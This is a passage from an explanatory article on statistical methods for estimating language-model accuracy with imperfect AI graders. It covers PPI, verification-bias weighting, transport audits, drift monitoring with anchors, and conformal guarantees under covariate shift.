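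The running example fails this test, since the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.21. With 100 fresh labels, the correction has a margin of error of 9.0 points, compared with 7.8 for the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction doesn't help at any model accuracy unless both exceed about 0.85. At 0.90, it helps for models that are between 17% and 83% accurate, so a grader can pass the test for one model and fail it for a more accurate one.

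Lee and colleagues checked seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none met the condition. Stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

Too few labels can also make a corrected ranking worse than a raw one. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena and repeated the test over 100 random splits of the data. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the raw verdicts gave exactly the right ranking in 86% of splits, but correcting them with a tenth of the labels reduced this to 46%. With 40% of the labels, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw one. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never gave the right ranking, so even a correction with a tenth of the labels raised the figure, to 37%.

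These results don't apply to PPI++, which in large samples is never less precise than using the labels alone. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on human votes for three pairs of recent models, with 41 to 49 labels per pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction. But the graders' J values were 0.14 to 0.46, which implies a savings factor of at most about 1.3. For the labels alone, the standard formula gives intervals about 25 points wide, so these weak graders seem to have added little or nothing.

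### Splitting labels between correct and incorrect outputs

An evaluator who uses the error-rate correction can shorten the interval by controlling how many correct and incorrect outputs the labeled set contains. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that is approximately optimal for an accurate grader:

incorrect outputs ÷ correct outputs = (1 ÷ pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

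The rule assigns more labels to correct outputs when the pass rate is high, because sensitivity then has more influence on the score. It also assigns more to whichever kind of output the grader gets wrong more often. Lee and colleagues found that the rule gave shorter intervals than an even split. In the running example, it would divide 100 labels into about 69 for correct outputs and 31 for incorrect ones, reducing the margin of error from 10.0 points with an even split to 9.0. A random sample, with about 80 correct and 20 incorrect, would do just as well.

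The rule is also hard to apply to a new model, because nobody knows which outputs are correct until people have labeled them. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten correct and ten incorrect outputs to estimate the error rates. If the new model is right 95% of the time, finding ten incorrect outputs by random sampling takes about 200 labels.

Specificity is difficult to measure on a good model because the model makes few mistakes. At 95% accuracy, 100 random labels contain about five mistakes, and about one such sample in eight contains two or fewer. With five mistakes, the margin of error on specificity is about 35 points. An unnoticed 20-point drop in specificity would inflate the corrected accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it would make a 5% failure rate look like 3.6%, which matters when the evaluation is about failures.

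### Using the grader's verdicts to find mistakes

In the running example, about two thirds of the successor's rejected outputs are mistakes, compared with about 5% of its passed outputs, so people will find mistakes much faster among the rejected ones.

But a sample chosen this way no longer represents the successor's outputs. Suppose the grader passes 760 of 1,000 outputs and rejects the other 240, and people label 38 of the passed outputs and 60 of the rejected ones.

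| Verdict | Labeled outputs | Correct | Incorrect | Weight | Implied correct outputs per 1,000 | Implied incorrect outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 38 | 36 | 2 | 760 ÷ 38 = 20 | 720 | 40 |
| Rejected | 60 | 20 | 40 | 240 ÷ 60 = 4 | 80 | 160 |

Counting the 98 labels equally gives an accuracy of 57%, a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.95. Multiplying each label by its weight gives the true values of 80%, 0.90 and 0.80.

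Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described this problem, called verification bias, for medical tests in 1983. Doctors often order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose screening test was positive, which distorts the screening test's apparent error rates. Begg and Greenes' correction works like the table. It estimates how often each screening result is right among verified patients, then applies those rates to everyone screened.

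The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, the decision to label doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. It fails if annotators skip answers that are hard to check, or if engineers label only outputs that look suspicious. Weighting can't help if people label only rejected outputs, because none of the passed outputs are checked for mistakes. Old labels need the same correction before reuse if people used the verdict to choose which outputs to label.

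### How many passed and rejected outputs to label

Stratified sampling divides outputs into groups and samples at random within each group. The evaluator finds the share of sampled outputs that are correct in each group, then averages these shares, weighted by group size, to estimate the overall score. The best number of labels for each group is proportional to the group's size times √[c(1 − c)], where c is the share of its outputs that are correct. Larger groups, and groups where c is closer to one half, therefore get more labels.

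The best split also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The next table shows approximate margins of error, in percentage points, for 100 labels in the running example when the evaluator knows the pass rate precisely.

| Passed outputs labeled | Rejected outputs labeled | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 14 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| 76 (as in a random sample) | 24 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 15.9 |
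| 60 | 40 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 30 |

A split of 60 and 40 is best for estimating accuracy. With that split, 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 200 random labels would without the grader, while PPI++ on a random sample of 100 is equivalent to 175. Labeling 80 rejected outputs and 20 passed ones finds many more mistakes, but it measures accuracy no better than ignoring the grader and makes specificity almost twice as uncertain as a random sample does. The grader has already caught the mistakes among the rejected outputs, but specificity also depends on how many mistakes it passed, and 20 labels will find only about one of those. Labeling rejected outputs improves the estimate of sensitivity instead, because it finds correct answers that the grader rejected.

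The old labels can guide the split at little risk. If they lead the evaluator to choose a split of 60 and 40, but specificity has dropped to 0.60, the margin of error is 6.8 points, the same as for PPI++ on a random sample. The estimate is still unbiased because the fresh labels supply the correct shares. The risk grows if the evaluator takes nearly all the labels from one group because the old labels suggest the grader makes few errors in the other. For example, a grader that never passed a wrong answer from the predecessor may pass some from the successor.

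Evaluators can also form groups by subject. Dorner and colleagues calculated the savings factor separately for the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the factor was below two in every subject. The factor exceeded two in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4, and in one when Llama did. These figures measure what the grader's verdicts add within each subject, in addition to any benefit from grouping.

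### Active sampling

Active sampling gives each output its own chance of being labeled, based on how uncertain its label seems. The evaluator predicts the chance that each output is correct, using the verdict and other features, and labels the uncertain ones more often. The estimate then combines predictions and labels:

estimate = average prediction on all outputs + (1 ÷ number of outputs) × sum over labeled outputs of [(label − prediction) ÷ chance of being labeled]

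Chen and colleagues give a formula of this kind for when an output's chance of being labeled depends on its features and verdict. Dividing by that chance has the same effect as the weights in the verification-bias example. A labeled output that had a 5% chance of being labeled stands for 20 similar outputs. As with the recalibrated grader, poor predictions don't bias the estimate if they are independent of the labels that correct them. Active sampling also requires that every output had a known, nonzero chance of being labeled.

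Using task difficulty to decide which outputs to label can reduce the margin of error. As in the previous section, suppose half of the tasks are easy and the successor gets 95% of them right, compared with 65% of the hard ones. If the grader's error rates are the same on both, it passes 40 wrong answers per 1,000 outputs, 35 of them on hard tasks. About 11% of passed answers to hard tasks are wrong, compared with 1% for easy tasks. The best split of 100 labels gives 41 to passed answers on hard tasks, 19 to passed answers on easy tasks, 27 to rejected answers on hard tasks, and 13 to rejected answers on easy tasks. The margin of error on accuracy falls from 5.5 points to 4.8.

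Giving some outputs a very small chance of being labeled is risky because a single mistake can shift the estimate a lot. If easy outputs that the grader passed each have a 1% chance, and people find one unexpected mistake among them, it counts as 100 mistakes, which is 10 percentage points in a set of 1,000 outputs. Setting a minimum chance for every output limits this effect. Evaluators could also concentrate on outputs where two graders disagree, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders share errors, so many mistakes would be in outputs where the graders agree.

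## How can an evaluator tell that old labels no longer transfer?

Old labels no longer transfer when the correction learned from them gives the wrong score for the new model. Checks on unlabeled outputs can suggest where to look, but only fresh labels can measure the error. In the running example, reliably detecting a five-point error takes about 370 fresh labels, which would be enough on their own to estimate the new model's score to within about four points. Auditing the correction this way therefore saves labels only if the result supports many later uses of the grader.

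### Checks that need no fresh labels

The evaluator can train a classifier to tell the old model's outputs from the new model's, then test it on outputs it has not seen. If the classifier is right about half the time, the two sets look alike. With 500 test outputs split evenly between the models, an accuracy above about 54% is unlikely to be due to chance.

A harmless change of style can raise a false alarm. If the new model opens every answer with a one-sentence summary, the classifier will almost always tell its answers from the old model's, even if the summary makes no difference to the grader. The classifier can also miss a real failure. Suppose the old model's bad legal memos left out the deciding case, while the new model's bad memos rely on a case that a higher court has overruled. If the memos have the same length and layout, the classifier does little better than chance. A grader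 that doesn't check whether cases are still valid will then pass the new model's bad memos.

This kind of false alarm occurred in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark. On the coverage measure described earlier, the larger Llama model scored 19% and the deliberately unhelpful system scored 26%. The old calibration still worked for the larger model but failed for the unhelpful system. Any threshold on this measure that rejected the unhelpful system would also have rejected the larger model.

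**A shift in the grader's scores** is not a reliable sign that old labels no longer transfer. In the running example, the pass rate rises from 62% to 76% because the successor is better, so an alarm on the pass rate would go off even though the grader's error rates haven't changed. The pass rate can also stay at 62% when both the grader and the model get worse. If the grader's specificity falls to 0.70 and the new model's accuracy falls to 0.53, the grader passes more wrong answers, which offsets the drop in correct answers passed.

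For graders that give numerical scores, Landesberg and Narayan use a more informative version of this check, measuring the share of new scores that lie outside the range the old labels cover. If that share is more than 5% and the learned relationship is flat at the edge of the range, they advise against reporting the new system's score as a number. The check shows only that no old labels support the learned relationship outside that range, where it could still be correct.

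Disagreement among graders is an imperfect sign that old labels no longer transfer. Suppose a second grader dislikes bulleted lists and the successor uses more of them. The two graders will disagree more often, even though the first is as accurate as before. If both graders miss the overruled case, they will agree, and the evaluator will see nothing wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that graders repeat each other's errors, so this second outcome is likely.

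How often two graders disagree also depends on the evaluated model's accuracy. If both have the error rates of the running example and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 24% of the predecessor's outputs and 21% of the successor's. The rate falls only because the successor gives more correct answers, but the drop could be mistaken for an improvement in the graders' reliability.

These checks can still guide active sampling, for instance by raising the chance of labeling the outputs that the classifier scores as most unfamiliar.

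### The transport audit

Landesberg and Narayan test the old correction directly by obtaining reference labels for a small random sample of the new system's responses. The residual is the label minus the prediction learned from the base system. As the third section explained, its average is exactly the error in the estimated score:

true score − estimated score = average residual over all the new system's outputs

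The residual has two possible sources. The relationship between scores and labels may differ between the systems, or the old sample may have been too small to learn it accurately. The error from a small sample shrinks as the number of old labels grows.

The audit is a one-sample t-test of whether the average residual is zero:

t = average residual in the sample ÷ (standard deviation of the residuals ÷ √number of fresh labels)

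If the test finds no significant difference, Landesberg and Narayan reuse the old calibration. If it finds one, the evaluator either recalibrates with labels from the new system or makes no claim about the level of that system's score, but may still report how the systems rank.

The researchers audited the four systems from the third section. Because they ran four tests, they divided the usual 5% significance level by four, to 1.25%. Only the unhelpful system failed, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting for that error puts its score at about 0.48, well below the other systems' scores of about 0.75, so it still ranks last. An evaluator comparing a successor with its predecessor can't assume the ranking will hold, because a much smaller error could reverse a gap of a few points.

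An evaluator can sometimes correct the level instead of refusing to report it. Adding the average residual to the estimate gives an unbiased score, by the same logic as the rectifier in PPI. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but prefer recalibration, because the addition corrects only the average. That limitation is a good reason to recalibrate if the evaluator will use individual predictions, but it matters little if they need only the average.

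The fresh labels have to come from a random sample. In Crayton's study of prompt pressure, the scoring system's F1 was 0.916 on a balanced sample but 0.669 on one that deliberately included many difficult responses. An evaluator who compared old labels from a random sample with fresh labels on hard cases would see a large drop in F1 even if nothing had changed.

### What a failed audit means

A failed audit shows that the estimate is wrong, but not that the grader behaves differently on the new outputs. In the running example, the old predictive values put the successor's accuracy at 0.70 when it is 0.80. An audit of those predictions with 100 fresh labels would fail about nine times in ten, even though the grader's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

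A second experiment by Landesberg and Narayan probably illustrates this. GPT-4o mini graded computer programs, and unit tests supplied the true labels. The researchers learned the calibration on programs written by GPT-4o, then audited it on programs from four other systems.

| System that wrote the programs | Share of programs that pass the unit tests | Difference from the base system | Result of the audit |
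|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt (base) | 87.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.2 points | Passed |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | 0 | Passed |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | Failed, residual −6.5 points |
| Deliberately buggy system | 56.0% | −31.4 points | Failed, residual −28.0 points |

The GPT-4o mini result can be explained without self-preference, to which Landesberg and Narayan attribute it because the grader was judging its own programs. They report that J on code correctness was only 0.05, so the grader could hardly tell working programs from broken ones. Predictions learned from such a grader stay close to the base system's 87% whichever system wrote the programs, so the residual is roughly the difference in true accuracy. Self-preference may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

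The evaluator should therefore audit the correction they intend to use. For the error-rate correction in the running example, the old labels imply that the successor's accuracy is 0.80 and its pass rate is 0.76, so human labels should average 4 percentage points higher than the verdicts. The audit checks whether the fresh labels show this difference, as they should, apart from chance, if the error rates have not changed.

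### Errors that cancel in the average

An average residual of zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. Suppose that, on the successor's outputs, the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and its specificity from 0.80 to 0.60. Per 1,000 outputs, it now passes 680 of the 800 correct ones instead of 720, and 80 of the 200 incorrect ones instead of 40. The pass rate is still 76%, correcting it with the old error rates still gives an accuracy of 0.80, and the human labels still average 4 points above the verdicts, so the audit doesn't detect the change.

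Calculating the residuals separately for passed and rejected outputs reveals the change:

| | Expected from the old error rates | On the successor's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed outputs that are correct | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Rejected outputs that are correct | 33.3% | 50.0% |

With about 65 labels on rejected outputs, an evaluator would detect the second difference in 80% of samples (80% power). For graders with numerical scores, Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the outputs into ten groups by score and checking the average residual in each. They also recommend separate tests for subgroups when fairness matters.

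Finer checks need many more labels. Spreading 370 labels over ten equal groups leaves 37 in each, enough to detect an error of about 16 points in a group, or about 21 points after allowing for ten tests. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false-alarm rates in the range of 20% to 30% takes 292 truly negative responses under each condition. For a grader of correctness, a false alarm is a wrong pass, so the truly negative responses are the incorrect outputs. If a successor is right 80% of the time, getting 292 incorrect outputs would take a random sample of about 1,460.

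### Why a non-significant result does not license reuse

Fiedler's warning about intervals that include zero also applies to audits, because a small sample can miss a harmful error. Suppose an evaluator audits the running example with 100 fresh labels and finds an average residual of −3 points. With a standard error of 3.4 points, that average isn't significantly different from zero. But the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +4 points, so the old correction could easily be overstating the score by more than 5 points.

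Treating this result as a pass also rewards evaluators for collecting fewer labels, because a smaller audit is less likely to detect an error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system and reuse the calibration if the test doesn't reject it. With that many labels, the test would easily detect an error as large as the unhelpful system's. But with 50 labels in the running example, it would miss a five-point error 82% of the time.

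An equivalence test assumes that the old correction's error is too large until the data show otherwise. The evaluator decides in advance what size of error is too large, say 5 points. Two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, must then rule out an error of +5 or more and an error of −5 or less. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average residual and reuses the old correction only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. If the true error is exactly 5 points, the correction passes at most about 5% of the time.

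The table compares the two tests for a fixed correction and the unchanged grader's residual variance of 0.118.

| Fresh labels | Chance that the ordinary test misses a 5-point error | Chance that the equivalence test passes when there is no error | Margin of error on the successor's score from the labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 0% | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 69% | 0% | 7.8 points |
| 200 | 46% | 32% | 5.5 points |
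| 400 | 17% | 79% | 3.9 points |
| 800 | 2% | 99% | 2.8 points |

With fewer than about 130 fresh labels, the equivalence test can't establish that an old correction is right to within 5 points, because the 90% interval is more than 10 points wide. An evaluator with 100 fresh labels can still discover that the correction is badly wrong.

### When an audit saves labels

The number of labels needed for 80% power follows from the variance of the residual:

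to detect a 5-point error: (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.118 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 370 labels

to show equivalence within 5 points when there is no error: (1.64 + 1.28)² × 0.118 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 400 labels

At 12 minutes per label, 370 labels take about 74 hours. From these labels alone, the evaluator could measure the successor's accuracy to within 4.1 points. Combining them with many grader verdicts in PPI++ would reduce the margin to 3.1 points. A successful equivalence test with the same labels would show only that the old correction is probably off by less than 5 points.

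Tolerating a larger error doesn't change this. Detecting a 15-point error takes about 41 labels, and those labels alone can estimate the score to within about 12 points. A more accurate grader reduces the number of labels an audit needs, but it makes PPI on those labels more precise to the same extent. For a single overall score, the evaluator should therefore use the fresh labels to estimate the score rather than to decide whether to trust the old ones.

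These figures are also for testing whether the old correction, treated as a fixed number, is right. The correction could be wrong just because the old labels were an unlucky sample. To conclude that the grader's error rates have changed, the evaluator has to allow for chance in both sets of labels, which raises the requirement from about 370 fresh labels to about 1,300. An audit with 370 fresh labels that ignored the uncertainty in the old ones would fail about 13% of the time even if the error rates had not changed.

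An audit can save labels when its result applies to more than one score. Suppose the evaluator wants to measure the successor's accuracy in each of 20 task categories to within 5 points. With the grader's help, this takes about 140 labels per category, or 2,800 in total. One audit of 400 labels could instead support using the old error rates in all 20 categories. An audit can also save labels when the evaluator scores the same successor on new tasks every week for months.

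The saving still depends on the correction being about right within each category, which the audit doesn't test. The 400 labels show only that it is about right on average across the 20 categories. With just 20 labels in each, the correction could still be 15 points too high in one category and too low in another. An evaluator can reduce this risk by adding labels in the categories where the successor has changed most.

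### Monitoring over many releases

If an evaluator audits ten successive models at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% even if the old correction is right for all of them. The same problem arises within one audit if the evaluator tests repeatedly as labels come in. Testing after every 20 labels, up to 200, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

Small changes can also build up unnoticed. If the error grows by 2 points with each release, an audit with 370 labels that checks only the latest change will detect it about 20% of the time. After five releases, the error has grown by 10 points. An evaluator can detect this accumulated error by comparing each model with the original labeled set rather than the previous release.

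An anytime-valid test lets the evaluator check the result after every label and stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate. Many such tests work like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the old correction is too low:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × residual)

With a bet of 0.5, a residual of +0.2 raises the wealth by 10% and a residual of −0.2 lowers it by 10%. The evaluator may change the bet but must choose it before seeing the next label and keep it small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the average residual is zero, no betting strategy can make money on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at that level has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole period. To look for errors in both directions, the evaluator runs two series of bets and sets each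 alarm at 40.

The betting test by Tenzer and colleagues also uses unlabeled data, but it assumes label shift, so it can't check whether the grader's error rates have changed.

An evaluator who collects fresh labels doesn't need this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine PPI with an anytime-valid test. At each step, the monitor uses a few labeled outputs and a larger number of unlabeled ones to update a PPI estimate of the model's average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit for that average exceeds the upper confidence limit for the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the grader is.

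In the language-model test, each step supplied one labeled question and 15 unlabeled ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the true average error rate crossed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor that also used a grader's verdicts on the unlabeled questions raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. After the crossing, it therefore needed about 220 labels instead of 250. Stronger graders helped more, and with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at step 450 on average. These experiments generally allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%, and a stricter monitor would take longer.

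Zhang and colleagues also tested a label-free monitor on a stream of images that gradually became noisier. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The PPI monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while the label-free monitor never raised one.

The method tracks an average over the whole monitoring period, so it suits a gradual decline better than a change of model. If ten releases each had an error rate of 20% and the eleventh has 40%, the average over all eleven is only 22%. An evaluator should therefore restart the monitor at each release. The method also tracks the evaluated model's errors, not the grader's. To monitor the grader, the evaluator would count the grader's disagreements with human labels as errors and need a second grader to predict those disagreements on unlabeled outputs.

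### Did the model change or the grader?

Many evaluators reach their grader through an online service, and the provider may update it without notice. A fall in scores can then mean either that the evaluated model has become worse or that the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, which are old outputs with human labels that never change. The current grader re-scores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes in the evaluated model can't affect the anchors, so any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader.

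Li runs two anytime-valid tests, one for a fall in the scores of new outputs and one for a change in the anchor gap. If only the score test raises an alarm, the method attributes it to the evaluated system. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the score test (the guard window), the method attributes it to the grader. The window is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new outputs, and the score test may detect this before the anchor test does.

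The experiments used assistant responses from HelpSteer2 and summaries from TL;DR, two datasets with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, any change occurred at item 300, and Li repeated each condition 60 times. The main setup used 200 anchors and re-marked one after every five items.

| Change to the grader | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model, slightly more lenient | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
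| Stricter prompt, guard window of 50 items | Blamed on the grader in 91 of 120 runs | 115 of 120 runs |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300 items | Blamed on the grader in 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because the first test detects only falling scores, and as Li points out, a more lenient grader could hardly have triggered it. In half of the stricter-prompt runs, the evaluated system had also become worse, but the method still identifies only the grader as the cause, because a changed grader makes the evidence about the system unreliable. The evaluator then has to fix the grader and test the system again.

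Too few anchors can make the attribution misleading. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the anchor test wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grader to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on recent items raised a false alarm in 75% of the assistant-response streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor test.

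Old labels can serve as the anchors, since this use doesn't require them to be informative about the new model. When a successor arrives, the evaluator can run the grader on all 1,000 old outputs again and compare the new verdicts with the stored ones. Some verdicts will differ by chance, so the evaluator should first measure how many change when the same grader runs twice on the same outputs.

Anchors can't reveal an unchanged grader that fails on the new model's outputs, which is the main risk when the evaluated model is replaced. If the successor's mistakes are more persuasive, the grader will mark the old outputs exactly as before and pass more of the new mistakes. Li's method would then raise no alarm. If the grader instead rejects correct answers because they are in an unfamiliar format, the method will blame the system, although the system has not become worse. The evaluator needs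 both kinds of evidence:

| Verdicts on the old outputs | Residual on fresh labels | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Within the tolerated range | No important change on average | Reuse the old correction, if an equivalence test supports it |
| Changed | Any | The grader itself has changed | Recalculate the error rates on the old outputs, then audit again |
| Same as before | Outside the tolerated range | The old correction doesn't fit the new model's outputs | Estimate the score from the fresh labels |

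## Can a guarantee about individual grades survive a change of model?

A guarantee about individual grades survives a change of model only if the evaluator describes the change correctly or collects fresh labels. Weighting the old labels can restore the guarantee when only the mix of outputs has changed, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that have become more persuasive. The evidence is mixed. One grader met its guaranteed rate of agreement with people in at least 90% of trials when the labels came from different chatbots than the ones it graded. But confidence thresholds carried from one dataset to another missed their error target in 14 of 16 tests.

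### Two kinds of guarantee

An evaluator who acts on individual verdicts needs more than an accurate average score, and two kinds of guarantee can provide it.

A prediction set is a list of labels that contains the human's label with a stated probability, such as 95%. For a pass-or-fail grader, the set is "correct", "incorrect" or both, and a person has to decide when it is both. Selective grading lets the grader decide when it is confident enough and sends everything else to people. Its guarantee limits how often the grader's own decisions are wrong.

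Selective grading with 95% prediction sets can have an error rate above 5%. Suppose 60% of the sets hold a single label and the rest hold both. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the single-label sets, and 5 ÷ 60 = 8.3% of those are wrong.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds prediction sets from any grader that gives a probability for each label. With 1,000 old labels and a 95% target, it works as follows.

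1. For each old output, calculate a nonconformity score, here one minus the probability that the grader gave to the human's label. If the grader gave "correct" a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.10 if the human agreed and 0.90 if not.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.95 × (number of labels + 1), rounded up. With 1,000 labels, this threshold is the 951st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
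3. For a new output, include every label whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the grader gives "correct" a probability of 0.90, "incorrect" would score 0.90, so the set contains only "correct". If the grader gives "correct" 0.70, both labels go in.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 old outputs and the new one is equally likely. The new output's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so the chance that it is among the lowest 951 is just over 95%. This holds even if the grader is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong, though a poor grader produces more sets with both labels. The method needs at least 19 labels for a 95% target, because with fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of old scores.

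A new model breaks exchangeability because its outputs differ systematically from the old ones. In the earlier example, 20% of the predecessor's outputs and 70% of the successor's are long. If the sets contain the human's label for 98% of short outputs and 83% of long ones, then coverage, the share of sets that contain the human's label, is 95% for the predecessor but 87.5% for the successor.

### Letting the grader decide only when it is confident

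*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops selective grading for comparisons between two answers. The user chooses a target rate of agreement with people, such as 90%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. People then label a calibration set, which held about 500 comparisons in the main experiments.

The procedure starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the grader disagrees with people on the comparisons above it. It uses that count to calculate an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. If the limit is at most 10%, the procedure tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. A threshold with 22 comparisons above it passes only if the grader agrees with people on all of them. With 200 comparisons, the grader can disagree on up to 14, or 7%.

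The method guarantees that, for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, the grader will agree with people on at least 90% of the comparisons it decides. On summaries of online posts, the full method met a 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while grading 55.7% of the comparisons. When the researchers instead chose GPT-4's threshold so that the observed disagreement rate just met the target, with no margin for chance, the grader achieved the target agreement in only 47.5% of splits.

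The number of comparisons the grader can decide depends on the quality of its confidence estimates. Jung and colleagues prompt the grader with example judgments from several annotators, average the preferences it predicts for them, and treat disagreement among the predictions as low confidence. A cheap grader decides the comparisons it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. The comparisons that no grader decided were also harder for people, who agreed with each other on 81.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of the others.

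The guarantee assumes that calibration and test comparisons come from the same distribution. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers split Chatbot Arena data so that no evaluated model appeared in both the calibration and test sets.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Share of comparisons graded | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
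| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

This is encouraging for an evaluator who wants to reuse old labels, although the grader decided only 55.4% of comparisons at the 85% target, down from 63.2% when the models overlapped. A random division also puts weak and strong models in both groups, so the groups probably differ less than a predecessor and a much better successor would. Average agreement was less than a point above each target, so even a small loss of accuracy could have pushed it below.

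A selective rule can fail even if the grader's error rates stay the same, because the grader's predictive values also depend on the model's accuracy. In the running example, a guarantee that at least 80% of automatic rejections are right would hold for the predecessor (84%) but not for the successor (67%).

### Weighting the old scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend conformal prediction to a changed mix of inputs. Each old score receives a share of the total in proportion to its importance weight, and the threshold is the score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 95%. The new output takes a share too:

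new output's share = its weight ÷ (sum of the old weights + its weight)

Nobody has labeled the new output, so its score is unknown and the method treats it as infinitely high. If all the weights are equal, the new output's share of the total weight is 1 ÷ (number of labels + 1), and the result is ordinary conformal prediction.

In the length example, short outputs have a weight of 0.375 and long ones 3.5. Fifty old labels, 40 on short outputs and 10 on long ones, have a total weight of 40 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5 = 50. The table shows what happens when the new output is long.

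| Old labels | New output's share | Consequence for a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 ÷ 53.5 = 6.5% | The old scores add up to only 93.5%, so the set must contain both labels |
| 100 | 3.5 ÷ 103.5 = 3.4% | The threshold can't be below the highest score of any old long output |
| 1,000 | 3.5 ÷ 1,003.5 = 0.3% | Up to 13 of the 200 old long outputs can lie above the threshold |

With 50 old labels, no informative 95% guarantee is possible for long outputs, however good the grader is. With 100, one is possible, but a single long output that the grader got badly wrong could make every set for a long output include both labels, because the threshold can leave out only 1.6% of the total weight and each long output carries 3.4%. Even with 50 old labels, a new short output carries only 0.7% of the weight, so the guarantee can be informative for short outputs when it isn't for long ones.

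The guarantee holds if the weights are exactly right and outputs of the same length have the same distribution of nonconformity scores for both models. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise made by aircraft wings. They shifted the distribution of two of the five input features and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 trials, average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights.

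Weighting made coverage vary more from trial to trial because it reduces the effective sample size. The 95% in a conformal guarantee is an average over possible labeled sets as well as over new outputs. With 1,000 equally weighted labels, coverage for a particular labeled set will usually be within 1.4 points of 95%. In the length example, the effective sample size is 390, so coverage will usually be within about 2.2 points of 95%.

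An evaluator who wants a guarantee for the labeled set they have can aim for a level above 95%, but the extra margin this requires can be large. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of 0.99. If the margin is scaled to the largest weight, it is as large as it would be with 21 times fewer labels, even though the shift is small. In the length example, 1,000 labels would count as about 286.

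### When the evaluator has to estimate the weights

With estimated weights, the guarantee holds for the mix of outputs that those weights imply, which may differ from the successor's actual mix. Suppose the weights imply that half of the successor's outputs are long, when the true share is 70%. If the method sets a threshold that covers 98.5% of short outputs and 91.5% of long ones, it would cover 95% of an even mix but only 93.6% of the successor's outputs. The loss of coverage cannot exceed the share of outputs that the weights assign to the wrong group, here 20 percentage points, and it is usually much smaller.

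In the wing experiment, estimated weights worked as well as the true ones, with average coverage of 91.0% for both logistic regression and random forests (a method that combines many decision trees). The conditions were favorable, since the data had only five features and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. They also gave some inputs infinite weight until the researchers limited the estimated probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

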